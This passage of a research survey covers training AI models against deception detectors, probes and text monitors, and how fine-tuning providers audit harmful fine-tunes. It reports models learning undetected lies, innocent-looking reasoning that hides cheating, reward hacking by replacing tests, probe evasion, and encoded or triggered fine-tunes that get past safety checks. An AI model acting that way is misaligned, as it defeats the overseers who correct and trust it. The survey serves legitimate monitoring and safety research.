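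A KL penalty limits the search for evasive wording by lowering the reward for unusual answers. With the detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong enough penalty reduced deception towards zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same stilted template, which any reader would have noticed. The penalty mattered less with the detector that caught 91% of lies.

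The KL penalty can only keep a model close to its reference model, so it protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave started from a chat model that its developer had already trained to be honest, and they note that other starting models might give different results. A strong penalty can also stop a model from learning a customer's task, as it did in the arithmetic experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. Cundy and Gleave question whether a penalty as strong as theirs is practical for the largest models, since developers train reasoning models with increasingly weak penalties.

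### Probes after a text monitor has failed

Training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes open models that earned one reward for completing a task and another for reasoning that looked harmless to a text monitor. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continued to cheat. This happened on a task that rewarded only cheating, and even on programming problems that had an honest solution.

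Linear probes on the hidden states behind the reasoning still caught most of the cheating after the text monitor had failed. The probes were not part of the reward, so the result does not show that they would still work if used as a training target. It also does not settle whether training against one monitor weakens others, although the cheating remained detectable here. The catch rate does not show how many false alarms the probes raised.

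A probe threshold set before fine-tuning can fail afterwards even when no monitor affects the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to their original model to tell whether a logical statement followed from given facts. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the same probe still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its old threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that did not follow. In the models that stayed honest, the old threshold still classified at least 91% of cases correctly. A provider could not have known in advance whether the threshold would still work, so it would have to check it against labelled cases after every training run.

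## Whether monitors left out of training stay reliable

The usual answer to Goodhart's law is to train on some monitors and hold out the others for checking. This works only if training on one monitor leaves the others accurate. When training makes a held-out monitor less accurate, researchers call the effect feedback spillover.

Spillover can occur without any change in hidden states. Suppose two fixed monitors each miss 10% of cheating answers, and a model learns to cheat only in ways that the monitor used in training misses. If the monitors' errors are unrelated, the held-out monitor still catches 90% of this cheating. If both miss the same 10%, it catches none. The developer therefore needs to know how much their errors overlap, which cannot be determined from each monitor's accuracy alone.

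### Six monitors on one coding task

The Aether researchers measured spillover in 2026 by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The reward depended on passing a test that the model could see, so code written only to pass that test earned as much as a real solution. Honest runs levelled off at a task score of about 60%, which made cheating the better strategy. One monitor at a time supplied a penalty:

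$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda P_{\text{monitor}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and $P_{\text{monitor}}$ is the monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, a cheating answer that passes earns 0 if its suspicion score is 1, but 0.8 if its suspicion score is 0.2. Many runs used this setting. In others, the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5 or raised it gradually from 0 to 1 because they wanted some models to start cheating.

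Four of the six monitors used a language model to read the text. Two used a weak model, Claude 3 Haiku, which had an AUROC of 0.90 on sample answers, and two used a strong one, a DeepSeek chat model, which had 0.99. In each pair, one monitor read only the answer and the other also read the trained model's reasoning. The other two monitors were linear probes, one for deception in general and one for cheating on these problems. Both read a frozen copy of the original model, so they could get worse only if the trained model's text changed.

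The researchers analysed runs in which cheating exceeded 10% at some point. Most monitors degraded slightly even without a penalty, so they subtracted that loss in the comparison. After this adjustment, training against the weak text monitors still degraded the probes. Training against a probe strongly degraded all the text monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. The model rarely fooled the strong text monitors, and training against them seemed to make most of the other monitors better at separating cheating from honest work.

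The Aether researchers write that they could not have predicted even the direction of the effects between probes and text monitors. They also cannot explain why held-out monitors sometimes degraded more than the monitor that supplied the penalty.

Even a strong monitor left out of training can degrade. In one run, the penalty came from the weak monitor that read the reasoning, and the model adopted a writing style that completely misled the weak monitors. It used much the same style when its code was honest, and the strong monitor began to rate honest answers as suspicious. This caused the fall in d′ from 3.75 to 1.25 described earlier. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would catch 92% of the cheating before training and only 14% afterwards. Both probes scored everything as suspicious, so they could no longer separate honest answers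 from cheating.

### Evasion and recalibration

To see which monitors failed together, the researchers calculated how much a held-out monitor's average score on cheating answers fell for each unit of decline in the training monitor's average:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{fall in the held-out monitor's average}}{\text{fall in the training monitor's average}}$$

In one example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 for the weak text monitor corresponded to a fall from 0.80 to 0.789 for a probe, so $\beta$ was about 0.11. When the training monitor was strong, $\beta$ for the weak text monitors was about 1 or higher, presumably because cheating that is hard for a strong monitor to detect is even harder for a weak one. The estimate of 1 or higher relies on extrapolation, because the few cheating answers that lowered the strong monitor's score often still received 0.9.

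The researchers repeated the calculation with d′ and found weaker links between monitors. Held-out monitors were therefore more likely to be evaded than degraded, although the researchers are unsure how seriously to take this difference. This may be because the same model writes both the honest and the cheating answers. If it picks up a reassuring style, the scores of both groups fall but the gap between them remains. A monitor degrades only when the new style affects the two groups differently or spreads their scores more widely.

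To choose a new threshold for an evaded monitor, a developer needs answers from the trained model and reliable labels for them. Honest answers are enough to set the false-alarm rate, but measuring the catch rate requires cheating answers. In a programming task, extra tests can supply the labels. For harmful advice, a person or another language model has to read the answers, and that language model is also a monitor that spillover may have affected.

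Recalibration can't repair degradation. Refitting a probe may help. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refit probes stayed informative even after the model was trained against continuously updated probes. Like recalibration, refitting requires labelled answers.

Held-out monitors tended to degrade gradually, so a developer who checks them a few times during training has a better chance of stopping a bad run than one who waits until the end. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the held-out monitor gives a good result, they are in effect optimising for that monitor.

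The researchers trained one model in one environment a few dozen times and divided those runs among several monitors and penalty schedules, so the samples were small. They advise against relying heavily on any single estimate of how two monitors are linked. The results are better evidence that spillover can cross between probes and text monitors than of how often it does.

### Judges with the same weaknesses

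Another experiment found spillover among language models from different developers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could cheat by replacing the test. A much larger Qwen model judged the answers and supplied a penalty. Over three runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges left out of training fell nearly as much.

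| Judge | Role | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Supplied the penalty | 43% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12–48% |

The intervals all exclude zero, but they are too wide to rank the held-out judges. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been too weak or the prompts poor. All four judges used the same prompt, which could have given them shared weaknesses. In any case, using judges from different companies was not enough to make their errors independent.

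The judges were about equally accurate on a test before training. When Wong and colleagues used each of them as the training monitor, the more capable ones lost less accuracy, which agrees with the Aether result for strong monitors. The earlier test scores alone would not have given a developer a reason to choose one judge over another.

Wong and colleagues also made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real judges and probes that had equal or higher accuracy before training. A real monitor tends to misjudge the same kinds of answer every time, which a model can exploit, but random errors have no such pattern. A held-out monitor that makes different mistakes from the monitors used in training may therefore be more useful than one that makes slightly fewer.

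### Accidental training on monitored reasoning

Keeping a monitor out of training also requires the training code to work as intended. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it treats its training monitors, alignment audits and deployment monitors as a test set. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that to test remedies. The training data for the remedy come from a third source.

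Anthropic also tested how much its training monitor's reliability depends on keeping the monitor out of training. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of cheating that the monitor reliably detected, making them less detectable. After one attempt, every kind of cheating would still have counted as a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the kinds tested fell below that level. Anthropic considers the repeated attempts unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against the monitor, an argument that applies only as long as the monitor is kept out of training.

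Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors of a model's written reasoning, since training could make the reasoning look harmless without changing what the model does. But a technical error let the reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but finds it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

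This was not the first such failure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) recounts a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that inspecting 100 random reward calculations would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one is

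$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. An automated test would suit rare errors better. It could alter only the reasoning in a transcript and check whether the reward changes.

OpenAI built a system to search its own training for a similar problem and found that some of the language models grading answers had been able to read the reasoning as well. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that a standard measure of how well the reasoning can be monitored stayed fairly constant. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised about deploying the models.

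The remaining concern is rare behaviour. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers its reward each time. That would be about 15 episodes per million, too few to show up in average rewards. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the measure of monitoring could stay the same because the rest of the model's reasoning had not changed. The reviewer considers serious suppression of this kind unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

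Preventing such accidents would not fully protect the reasoning. Redwood's researchers point out that training on a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, because the model does not sharply distinguish its reasoning from its answers. They suspect that this form of feedback spillover did more than the accidents to make Claude models' reasoning less revealing. It can occur even when the training code works correctly.

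### The rule against training on internal signals

Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train on internal signals, because doing so may damage the tools for checking a model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz stated the strict position in 2025, calling such training "the most forbidden technique". He distinguishes what an AI produces, the process that produces it, and the tool people use to inspect that process. He argues that developers may train on the product but never on the process or the tool, because training on the tool teaches the model to defeat it when they most need it to detect misbehavior.

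Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts this argument for language models but describes one possible exception. A brain-like system would store beliefs and desires separately, so a monitor could read the beliefs while the reward changed only the desires. No gradient would then push the beliefs to become unreadable. Language models lack this division. Byrnes later added that if even a brain-like system happened to form a deceptive plan that didn't trigger the monitor, the reward would make that plan more common. Cundy and Gleave saw language models learn such undetected lies without any gradient through the detector.

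Several results support Mowshowitz's warning. Frozen probes used as a training loss soon gave harmless scores to models that still wrote harmful answers, and in the Aether experiments, training on one probe also damaged monitors of other kinds. But leaving monitors out of training does not by itself keep them accurate. Most of the Aether monitors degraded slightly in runs without a penalty, and Bottman and Oblomkov's probe threshold failed in models trained without a monitor. A developer who trains only on outputs still has to check whether the monitors work.

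The objection can also extend to outputs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes the alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument that penalising visible misbehaviour rewards misbehaviour that looks good and leaves the problems that are hardest to find. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods developers now use to make models helpful and safe. The post favours training on some indicators of good behaviour and reserving others for evaluation.

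### An untouched and dissimilar test

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, argues that developers must have some test of what a model is really thinking that they never train on, and must not train on anything remotely similar to it. Otherwise, they cannot make a good case that the model has not learned to fool the test. This is narrower than a ban, because it would permit training on one internal signal if a sufficiently different one remained untouched.

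The spillover experiments support the demand for dissimilar monitors, but they also show that dissimilarity is hard to judge. A linear probe and a language model that reads answers seem very different, yet in the Aether experiments, training on either could degrade the other. Because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, both monitors depended entirely on the trained model's text, so a change in its style could affect both at once.

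A probe on the trained model's own hidden states can use information that the text may not contain. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, such probes still detected most of the cheating after training had defeated a text monitor. They are therefore a better candidate for Kokotajlo's test when the training monitor reads text, although training can change the hidden states they read, which would not happen with a frozen copy of the model.

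Two monitors may also degrade together, or they may have the same blind spots from the start. The Aether experiments measured whether monitors degrade together. A held-out monitor's d′ could stay unchanged even if the monitor missed the same cases as the one used in training.

### The case for research

Nanda, who advised on Wong's experiments, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already use stand-ins based on behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason not to use internal signals too. Some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as getting a model to act well for the right reasons rather than only because it knows it is in training.

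Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. A second model reading an application can detect that it mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening model's score depends on it. Their method penalises a model when its output changes in response to an unwanted concept in its hidden states, but allows it to keep representing the concept. The method reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without any change to the preference data, and linear probes refit afterwards could still detect the concept.

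Nanda also questions how much would be lost if training defeated internal tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be the final test of a model, and Nanda does not trust any existing lie detector. The tools also would not necessarily all fail together. If training defeats a linear probe, a non-linear one may still work, and a probe for another concept may be unaffected.

A commenter on the post objected that this reverses the burden of proof, because companies tend to assume that a useful method does no damage until somebody shows that it does. If training on an internal detector appeared to stop cheating, companies would probably adopt the method without a held-out detector good enough to reveal that the cheating had only become harder to see. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for such damage, and that finding out how dangerous these methods are is a high priority.

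One question Nanda left open was how much harder it is to break a probe when no gradient passes through it. Fel and colleagues found that their original probes stayed largely reliable under those conditions. Wong and colleagues, however, found that their models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already misread. After cheating had become common, the probe scored the same text an average of 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the trained model's hidden states than from the original model's. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found that a probe penalty caused no more of this shift than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

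These findings may be compatible, since Wong and colleagues report a fall in scores, which can let a model evade a probe without degrading it. The shift tended to be larger when the probe's penalty made up more of the total reward. When the researchers instead removed flagged answers from training, the shift disappeared, although models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had misread from the start.

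### How easily a model can hide a feature

Another argument, from a discussion on LessWrong, is that the danger depends on how shallow the monitored feature is. A feature is shallow if the model can encode it differently without harming its own thinking. Let $c_{\text{hide}}$ be the reward that a model loses by hiding a behaviour from the monitor, and $c_{\text{stop}}$ the reward that it loses by giving the behaviour up. Training should favour giving it up when

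$$c_{\text{stop}} < c_{\text{hide}}.$$

On this view, a linear probe is a poor defence against a behaviour that helps the model achieve almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, because hiding the behaviour is much easier for the model than giving it up. A signal tied to structures that the model needs for reasoning might withstand training, particularly if developers used it early and against a behaviour that the model could easily do without. Anyone who wants to train on an internal signal should therefore be able to explain why the signal is harder to change than the misbehaviour, though the argument's proponent expects that hardly anyone can.

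Evidence suggests that $c_{\text{hide}}$ is often small for a single frozen linear probe, because many other directions in the hidden state can carry the same information. Updating the probe during training makes hiding harder.

Wong and colleagues' results also show the effect of reducing $c_{\text{stop}}$. They replaced some of the hard programming problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%, so honest work earned more reward. Without any monitor, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Cheating also became less frequent in runs with a probe or a judge. A developer cannot calculate either cost in advance for a new task, but can at least measure how often the model succeeds honestly before reward training begins.

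## What providers of fine-tuning services can rely on

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fine-tuned the models themselves, so they knew which ones were harmful. A fine-tuning provider can read the same hidden states and weights, but must decide whether to release each model without knowing what the customer wants it for.

### What a provider sees and controls

A fine-tuning job begins with the customer's file of training examples. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Small files can still do damage, as Guo and colleagues' 100 benign examples did. The job record holds the number of epochs, the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the random seed, so the provider can repeat a run closely to test a change.

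The provider runs the training, so it can add a penalty, mix in safety examples or take readings at any step. OpenAI saves a copy of the model at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three for the customer. Readings from those copies would come too late to catch the early sign that Cao and colleagues found at step 25, after 200 examples. With a file of 1,600 examples, step 25 is an eighth of the way through the first epoch, so the provider would have to take readings during that epoch.

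After training, the provider has both the original and the fine-tuned model and can run them on the same inputs. If it also hosts the fine-tuned model, it receives every later request and already computes the hidden states, so a linear probe adds almost no computation. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe at one layer needs 8,192 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model.

The provider cannot see the customer's purpose. A file in unfamiliar notation may come from a chemist with a private shorthand or from someone disguising harmful content.

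### The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe

When a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many of the model's answers fail to meet a category's fixed pass threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. It also advises customers to run their own tests, since its categories don't cover every use.

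Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could fine-tune, describes checks before and after training. Microsoft first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check.

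Both companies describe checks on text but mention none on hidden states or weights, so customers have no grounds for assuming that such checks exist. Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether a model is deployable. That protects customers' privacy, but without the underlying scores, nobody can later tell how close a model came to the threshold.

### Services still open in late 2026

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Since 2 July 2026, organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days have also been unable to start new jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. In October, the final cut-off for existing customers was still 6 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

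OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The other fine-tuned models will keep answering requests after training has ended, although OpenAI approved them under whatever checks it used at the time. A provider can audit such models again with better tools.

Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it was expanding its fine-tuning service. Customers could train o4-mini by reinforcement learning from more than 13 regions and choose from more models to grade the answers. Microsoft also committed to offering training on one version of GPT-4o until at least late September 2026 and to hosting the trained models until 31 March 2027. For open models, customers can use Tinker, the Thinking Machines service described earlier.

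### An auditor that reads the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested a more thorough check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, access to the customer's file and to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to investigate. The agent had six tools:

- reading individual training examples
- requesting a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model compiled in chunks of 100 examples
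- sending the same prompt to both models
- running Python code
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running that benchmark after rewriting the requests to match the training data

Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the evidence for it.

The researchers used OpenAI's service to make eight harmful and five benign models. Two of the harmful models learned encodings, and two learned to comply under particular standing instructions. Two were trained on insecure code, one of them with a trigger. One was trained on a file in which 1% of the examples were harmful, and one on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The benign models were trained on general instructions, helpful answers, protein science, Kashmiri text and insecure code written for teaching. All eight harmful models got past the existing defences, and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged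 nothing in most of their training files.

The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits. The table shows how often audits of harmful models raised an alarm at two false-positive rates.

| Tools | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Prompts to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
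| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and prompts | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Data, prompts and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 0.849 |
| Data, prompts and rewritten benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| Data, prompts, rewritten benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 0.811 |
| The same with Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The best detection rate at 1% false positives was 56.2%, and at that setting the agent caught each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time. But the 1% is uncertain, because it represents a single false alarm in the 100 audits of benign models run for each set of tools. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and it is even less certain for new customers, because the 100 audits covered only five models.

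The last two rows of the table show that a few benign scores can greatly change the detection rate. Both sets of tools have an AUROC of 0.811, but at the 1% limit one detects 4.2% of harmful models and the other 56.2%. A provider might do better with the data, the prompts and the rewritten benchmark, which together have the highest AUROC and detected 45.3% of harmful models with no false alarms.

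### Why the training data reveal what standard tests miss

A standard benchmark asks for harmful help in plain language. Several of the harmful models had learned to give it only in a particular context, such as an encoding or a trigger. If $t(x)$ is the request $x$ rewritten in that context, the benchmark measures the first of these two probabilities, while the customer will make use of the second:

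$$P(\text{comply} \mid x) \approx 0, \qquad P(\text{comply} \mid t(x)) \gg 0.$$

The provider usually doesn't have to guess $t$, because the model learned the context from the training file, which normally contains examples of it. An agent that reads the file can rewrite the benchmark to match. In the table, replacing the standard benchmark with the rewritten one raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 1.9% to 45.3%. For both encodings, the agent worked out the code from a few training examples, sent the fine-tuned model encoded requests and received harmful answers.

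Reading a few examples isn't always enough. If 1% of a file is harmful, an agent that reads 20 random examples has only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one:

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

This is why the summary of the whole file helped with that model, even though the same tool worsened results in one of the combinations above. Number sequences were still the hardest case, because nothing in them reveals what the model will learn. Egler and colleagues also expect that a sophisticated attacker could build a dataset that the agent misunderstands, although their attempts to distract it failed.

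The same reasoning applies to internal monitors, so a provider can take each reading on $t(x)$ as well as on $x$. The frozen probes in He et al. worked well on encoded conversations once the model could read them. An auditing agent could produce the rewritten requests, both harmful and harmless, and the provider could run its probes on them. Egler et al. suggest adding linear probes to the agent's tools, but their agent worked from text alone, so the benefit of combining the agent with probes is unmeasured.

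Some of the agent's false alarms had a real basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and training on general instructions can unintentionally weaken refusals. A capable agent may also find a way to make an ordinary model misbehave, which is weak evidence that the fine-tuning was harmful. Comparing each harmful answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt helps separate these cases.

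### Fifty harmful jobs in 10,000

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 50 are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the agent catches about 28 of them and misses 22. It also flags 1% of the 9,950 harmless jobs, which is about 100. The share of flags that are right is therefore

$$\frac{28}{28 + 100} \approx 22\%,$$

or about one in five. The table compares this with two other settings.

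| Setting | Harmful jobs caught | Harmful jobs missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% detection, 1% false positives | 28 | 22 | 100 | 22% |
| 60.1% detection, 5% false positives | 30 | 20 | 498 | 6% |
| 49.4% detection, 0.1% false positives (assumed) | 25 | 25 | 10 | 71% |

Loosening the limit from 1% to 5% catches only two more harmful jobs and adds almost 400 false alarms. It seems better to accept slightly lower detection in return for far fewer false alarms. The 49.4% detection rate comes from a version in which ten agents audit a model separately and another reads their reports, investigates further and gives the final score. This version used only the training data and prompts and had no false positives. A single agent with the same tools detected only 5.6% with no false positives. The 0.1% false-positive rate in the table is an assumption,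 because testing a few benign models cannot establish a rate that low.

Even when four out of five flags are wrong, a flag raises the chance that a job is harmful from 0.5% to 22%, which justifies a closer look but not banning the customer. A pass lowers the chance to about 0.2%. Providers still have reason to keep monitoring after release because of the 22 harmful jobs that were missed.

What the provider does after a block matters as much as the detection rate. If every attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a customer who kept resubmitting would have a 94% chance of getting a harmful model through within five attempts. If the provider held the account for review after the first flag, that chance would fall to 44%. Real attempts are not independent, because the agent catches some kinds of harmful training far more often than others, but keeping track of earlier flags still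 helps. In its sample message for a blocked model, Microsoft asks the customer to review the data and resubmit the job. This is reasonable for an honest mistake, and it is safer if the provider counts the attempts.

### Costs and honest customers

An audit with the training data and prompts took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so auditing 10,000 jobs would add $10,000 to the $1.2 million cost of fine-tuning. But a single agent with those tools detected only 20.3% of harmful models, or about 10 of the 50, at a 1% false positive rate. The combination that detected 56.2% costs more. The version with ten agents also costs more, at roughly $11 per job if the final audit cost about as much as the others.

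People also have to examine the flags. If each of the 128 flagged jobs in the example takes a reviewer two hours, the review takes 256 hours, and about 200 of those go to harmless jobs. Customers who train often bear more of the burden. A firm that runs one harmless job a month would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year:

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 0.11$$

Customers have complained on OpenAI's developer forum about failed safety checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although it contained no disallowed topics, and asks what triggered the block. Another customer objects that OpenAI can block a dataset a month after a customer has spent time and money refining it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained a model on data that had previously passed, using the same seed and settings, and the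 new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this from happening again.

Individual complaints cannot show how common such errors are, but the last case suggests a simple precaution. Whenever a provider changes a check, it can run the new version on a fixed set of models it has already examined closely. If harmless models start to fail, the check is at fault. The same test would reveal a check that has started to pass harmful models, which customers are unlikely to report.

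### Adding internal readings

A provider that wants to use internal readings needs to fine-tune its own models for comparison. Cao and colleagues' results imply that the cut-off differs for each original model, so the provider would have to fine-tune each one on a range of datasets, measure harmful compliance from the answers and record the readings. Thirty such runs at $120 each would cost $3,600 per model. The provider could reuse the results for every customer who fine-tunes that model, until it changes the model or its training method.

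The reading should cover at least two token positions, because Cao and colleagues' frozen probe revealed weakened refusals only at the template's last token. A normal reading at the request's last token with a low reading at the template's last token suggests that the model still recognises harm but is less likely to refuse. A few safety examples may be enough to repair that, as they were in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Both readings come from the same pass through the model, so the second takes almost no extra computation.

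Comparing a frozen probe with a refit one helps locate a fault in the monitor. The provider needs labelled harmful and harmless cases and should test the refit probe on cases not used to refit it.

| Frozen probe at its old threshold | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refit probe's AUROC | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | High | High | The scores have hardly moved | Keep the probe |
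| Inaccurate | High | High | The scores have shifted | Set a new threshold |
| Inaccurate | Low | High | The information now lies along another direction | Replace the probe |
| Inaccurate | Low | Low | No linear probe can read the information at this position | Try other positions and a non-linear probe |

None of the four results shows that the model refuses. Lee and colleagues' harmful models often produced the second.

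Setting a new threshold takes a lot of data. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them will flag about ten. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. A 0.1% target needs about 10,000 prompts for the same relative precision. The prompts should resemble the customer's own traffic, because a law firm's questions may score differently on the fine-tuned model than general conversation does.

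If training constrained a reading, such as the distance on SBR's anchors, the provider should not use that reading to approve the model. The simplest safeguard is to store with each fine-tuned model a list of the readings included in its loss, and to disregard a normal result on any of them. The provider should also record whether it mixed refusals into the customer's data, because in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments the angle of the refusal direction was a poor indicator of compliance when refusals were mixed in.

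Other monitors have to stay out of training so that they can check the result. These held-out monitors can also degrade, as they did in the Aether experiments, so the provider should test them several times during training on labelled answers from fine-tuned models.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can also end up optimising against a monitor. OpenAI tells customers which categories a model failed and suggests using this information to improve the training data. That is fair to honest customers, who would otherwise have to guess what went wrong. But repeated attempts favour any data that pass those particular tests, including data that leave the model harmful in other ways. To guard against this, a provider can report its main tests in full and keep a smaller, different set that it never reports in detail.

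Providers should run behavioural tests alongside every internal reading and check complete answers, because Tian and colleagues found that a model can open with a refusal and then comply. They should also check answers to harmless requests that look harmful, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful requests.

### SafeTune

Few providers would want to write the code for much of this work from scratch. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) presents SafeTune, a library that measures how much safety a model has lost in fine-tuning and offers ways to restore it. More than thirty repair methods exist, but their inventors have mostly tested them on different models with different judges. SafeTune runs them under the same conditions and sorts them into four kinds.

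| Kind of repair | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | Edits the finished weights by arithmetic, in seconds | The fine-tuned model and reference models |
| Harden | Adds protection during fine-tuning, which takes hours | The original model and the customer's data |
| Unlearn | Trains the finished model away from harmful content | Examples to forget and examples to retain |
| Steer | Adjusts hidden states or output probabilities while the model answers | Any model, with directions or settings prepared in advance |

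Vaccine and Lisa belong to the second kind, which only someone who controls the fine-tuning can use. A provider can therefore use all four, but a company that has received a finished model without its training data cannot.

SafeTune measures damage by the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks,

$$\overline{RR} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{b=1}^{7} RR_b,$$

and reports how far it has fallen from the original model's. An average can hide a serious local failure. If refusals fall by 70 points on one benchmark and stay the same on the other six, the average falls by 10 points, exactly as it would if all seven had slipped by 10. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher average as certification, because it does not distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones. They report refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests separately, along with tests of general ability.

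The library also reads hidden states. One tool finds the refusal direction, and another measures spectral entropy, which is high when hidden states vary along many directions and low when they vary along only a few. A sharp fall in spectral entropy suggests that the model's representations have collapsed. Measuring it might have flagged a guard model like Hossain and colleagues' Granite Guardian, whose outputs became incoherent after fine-tuning. It would probably miss a model that writes fluent answers to harmful requests, because a model can do that without its representations collapsing.

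SafeTune uses the same measurements to diagnose the damage and to verify the repair, so a provider has to check in each case that the measurement is independent of the repair. For example, some steering methods push hidden states along the refusal direction, so a stronger reading along that direction afterwards would be no evidence of safety. The refusal benchmarks would be better evidence, as long as nobody had tuned the repair to score well on them. For a model trained on encoded data, the provider would also have to add tests in that encoding, which the library allows.

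### Internal monitors in production

Anthropic already runs monitors on its models' internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the company's interpretability team now prioritizes them. As models become more capable, they do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitoring their answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

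The team does not yet consider its internal monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, even though it knows how it trained the models they monitor. A provider of a fine-tuning service has less reason to rely on monitors alone, because its models have changed since it built the monitors, through training on data that somebody else chose. It can still use a probe that takes little compute to decide which jobs and requests to examine more closely, and base the decision to release a model on tests of the model's answers.
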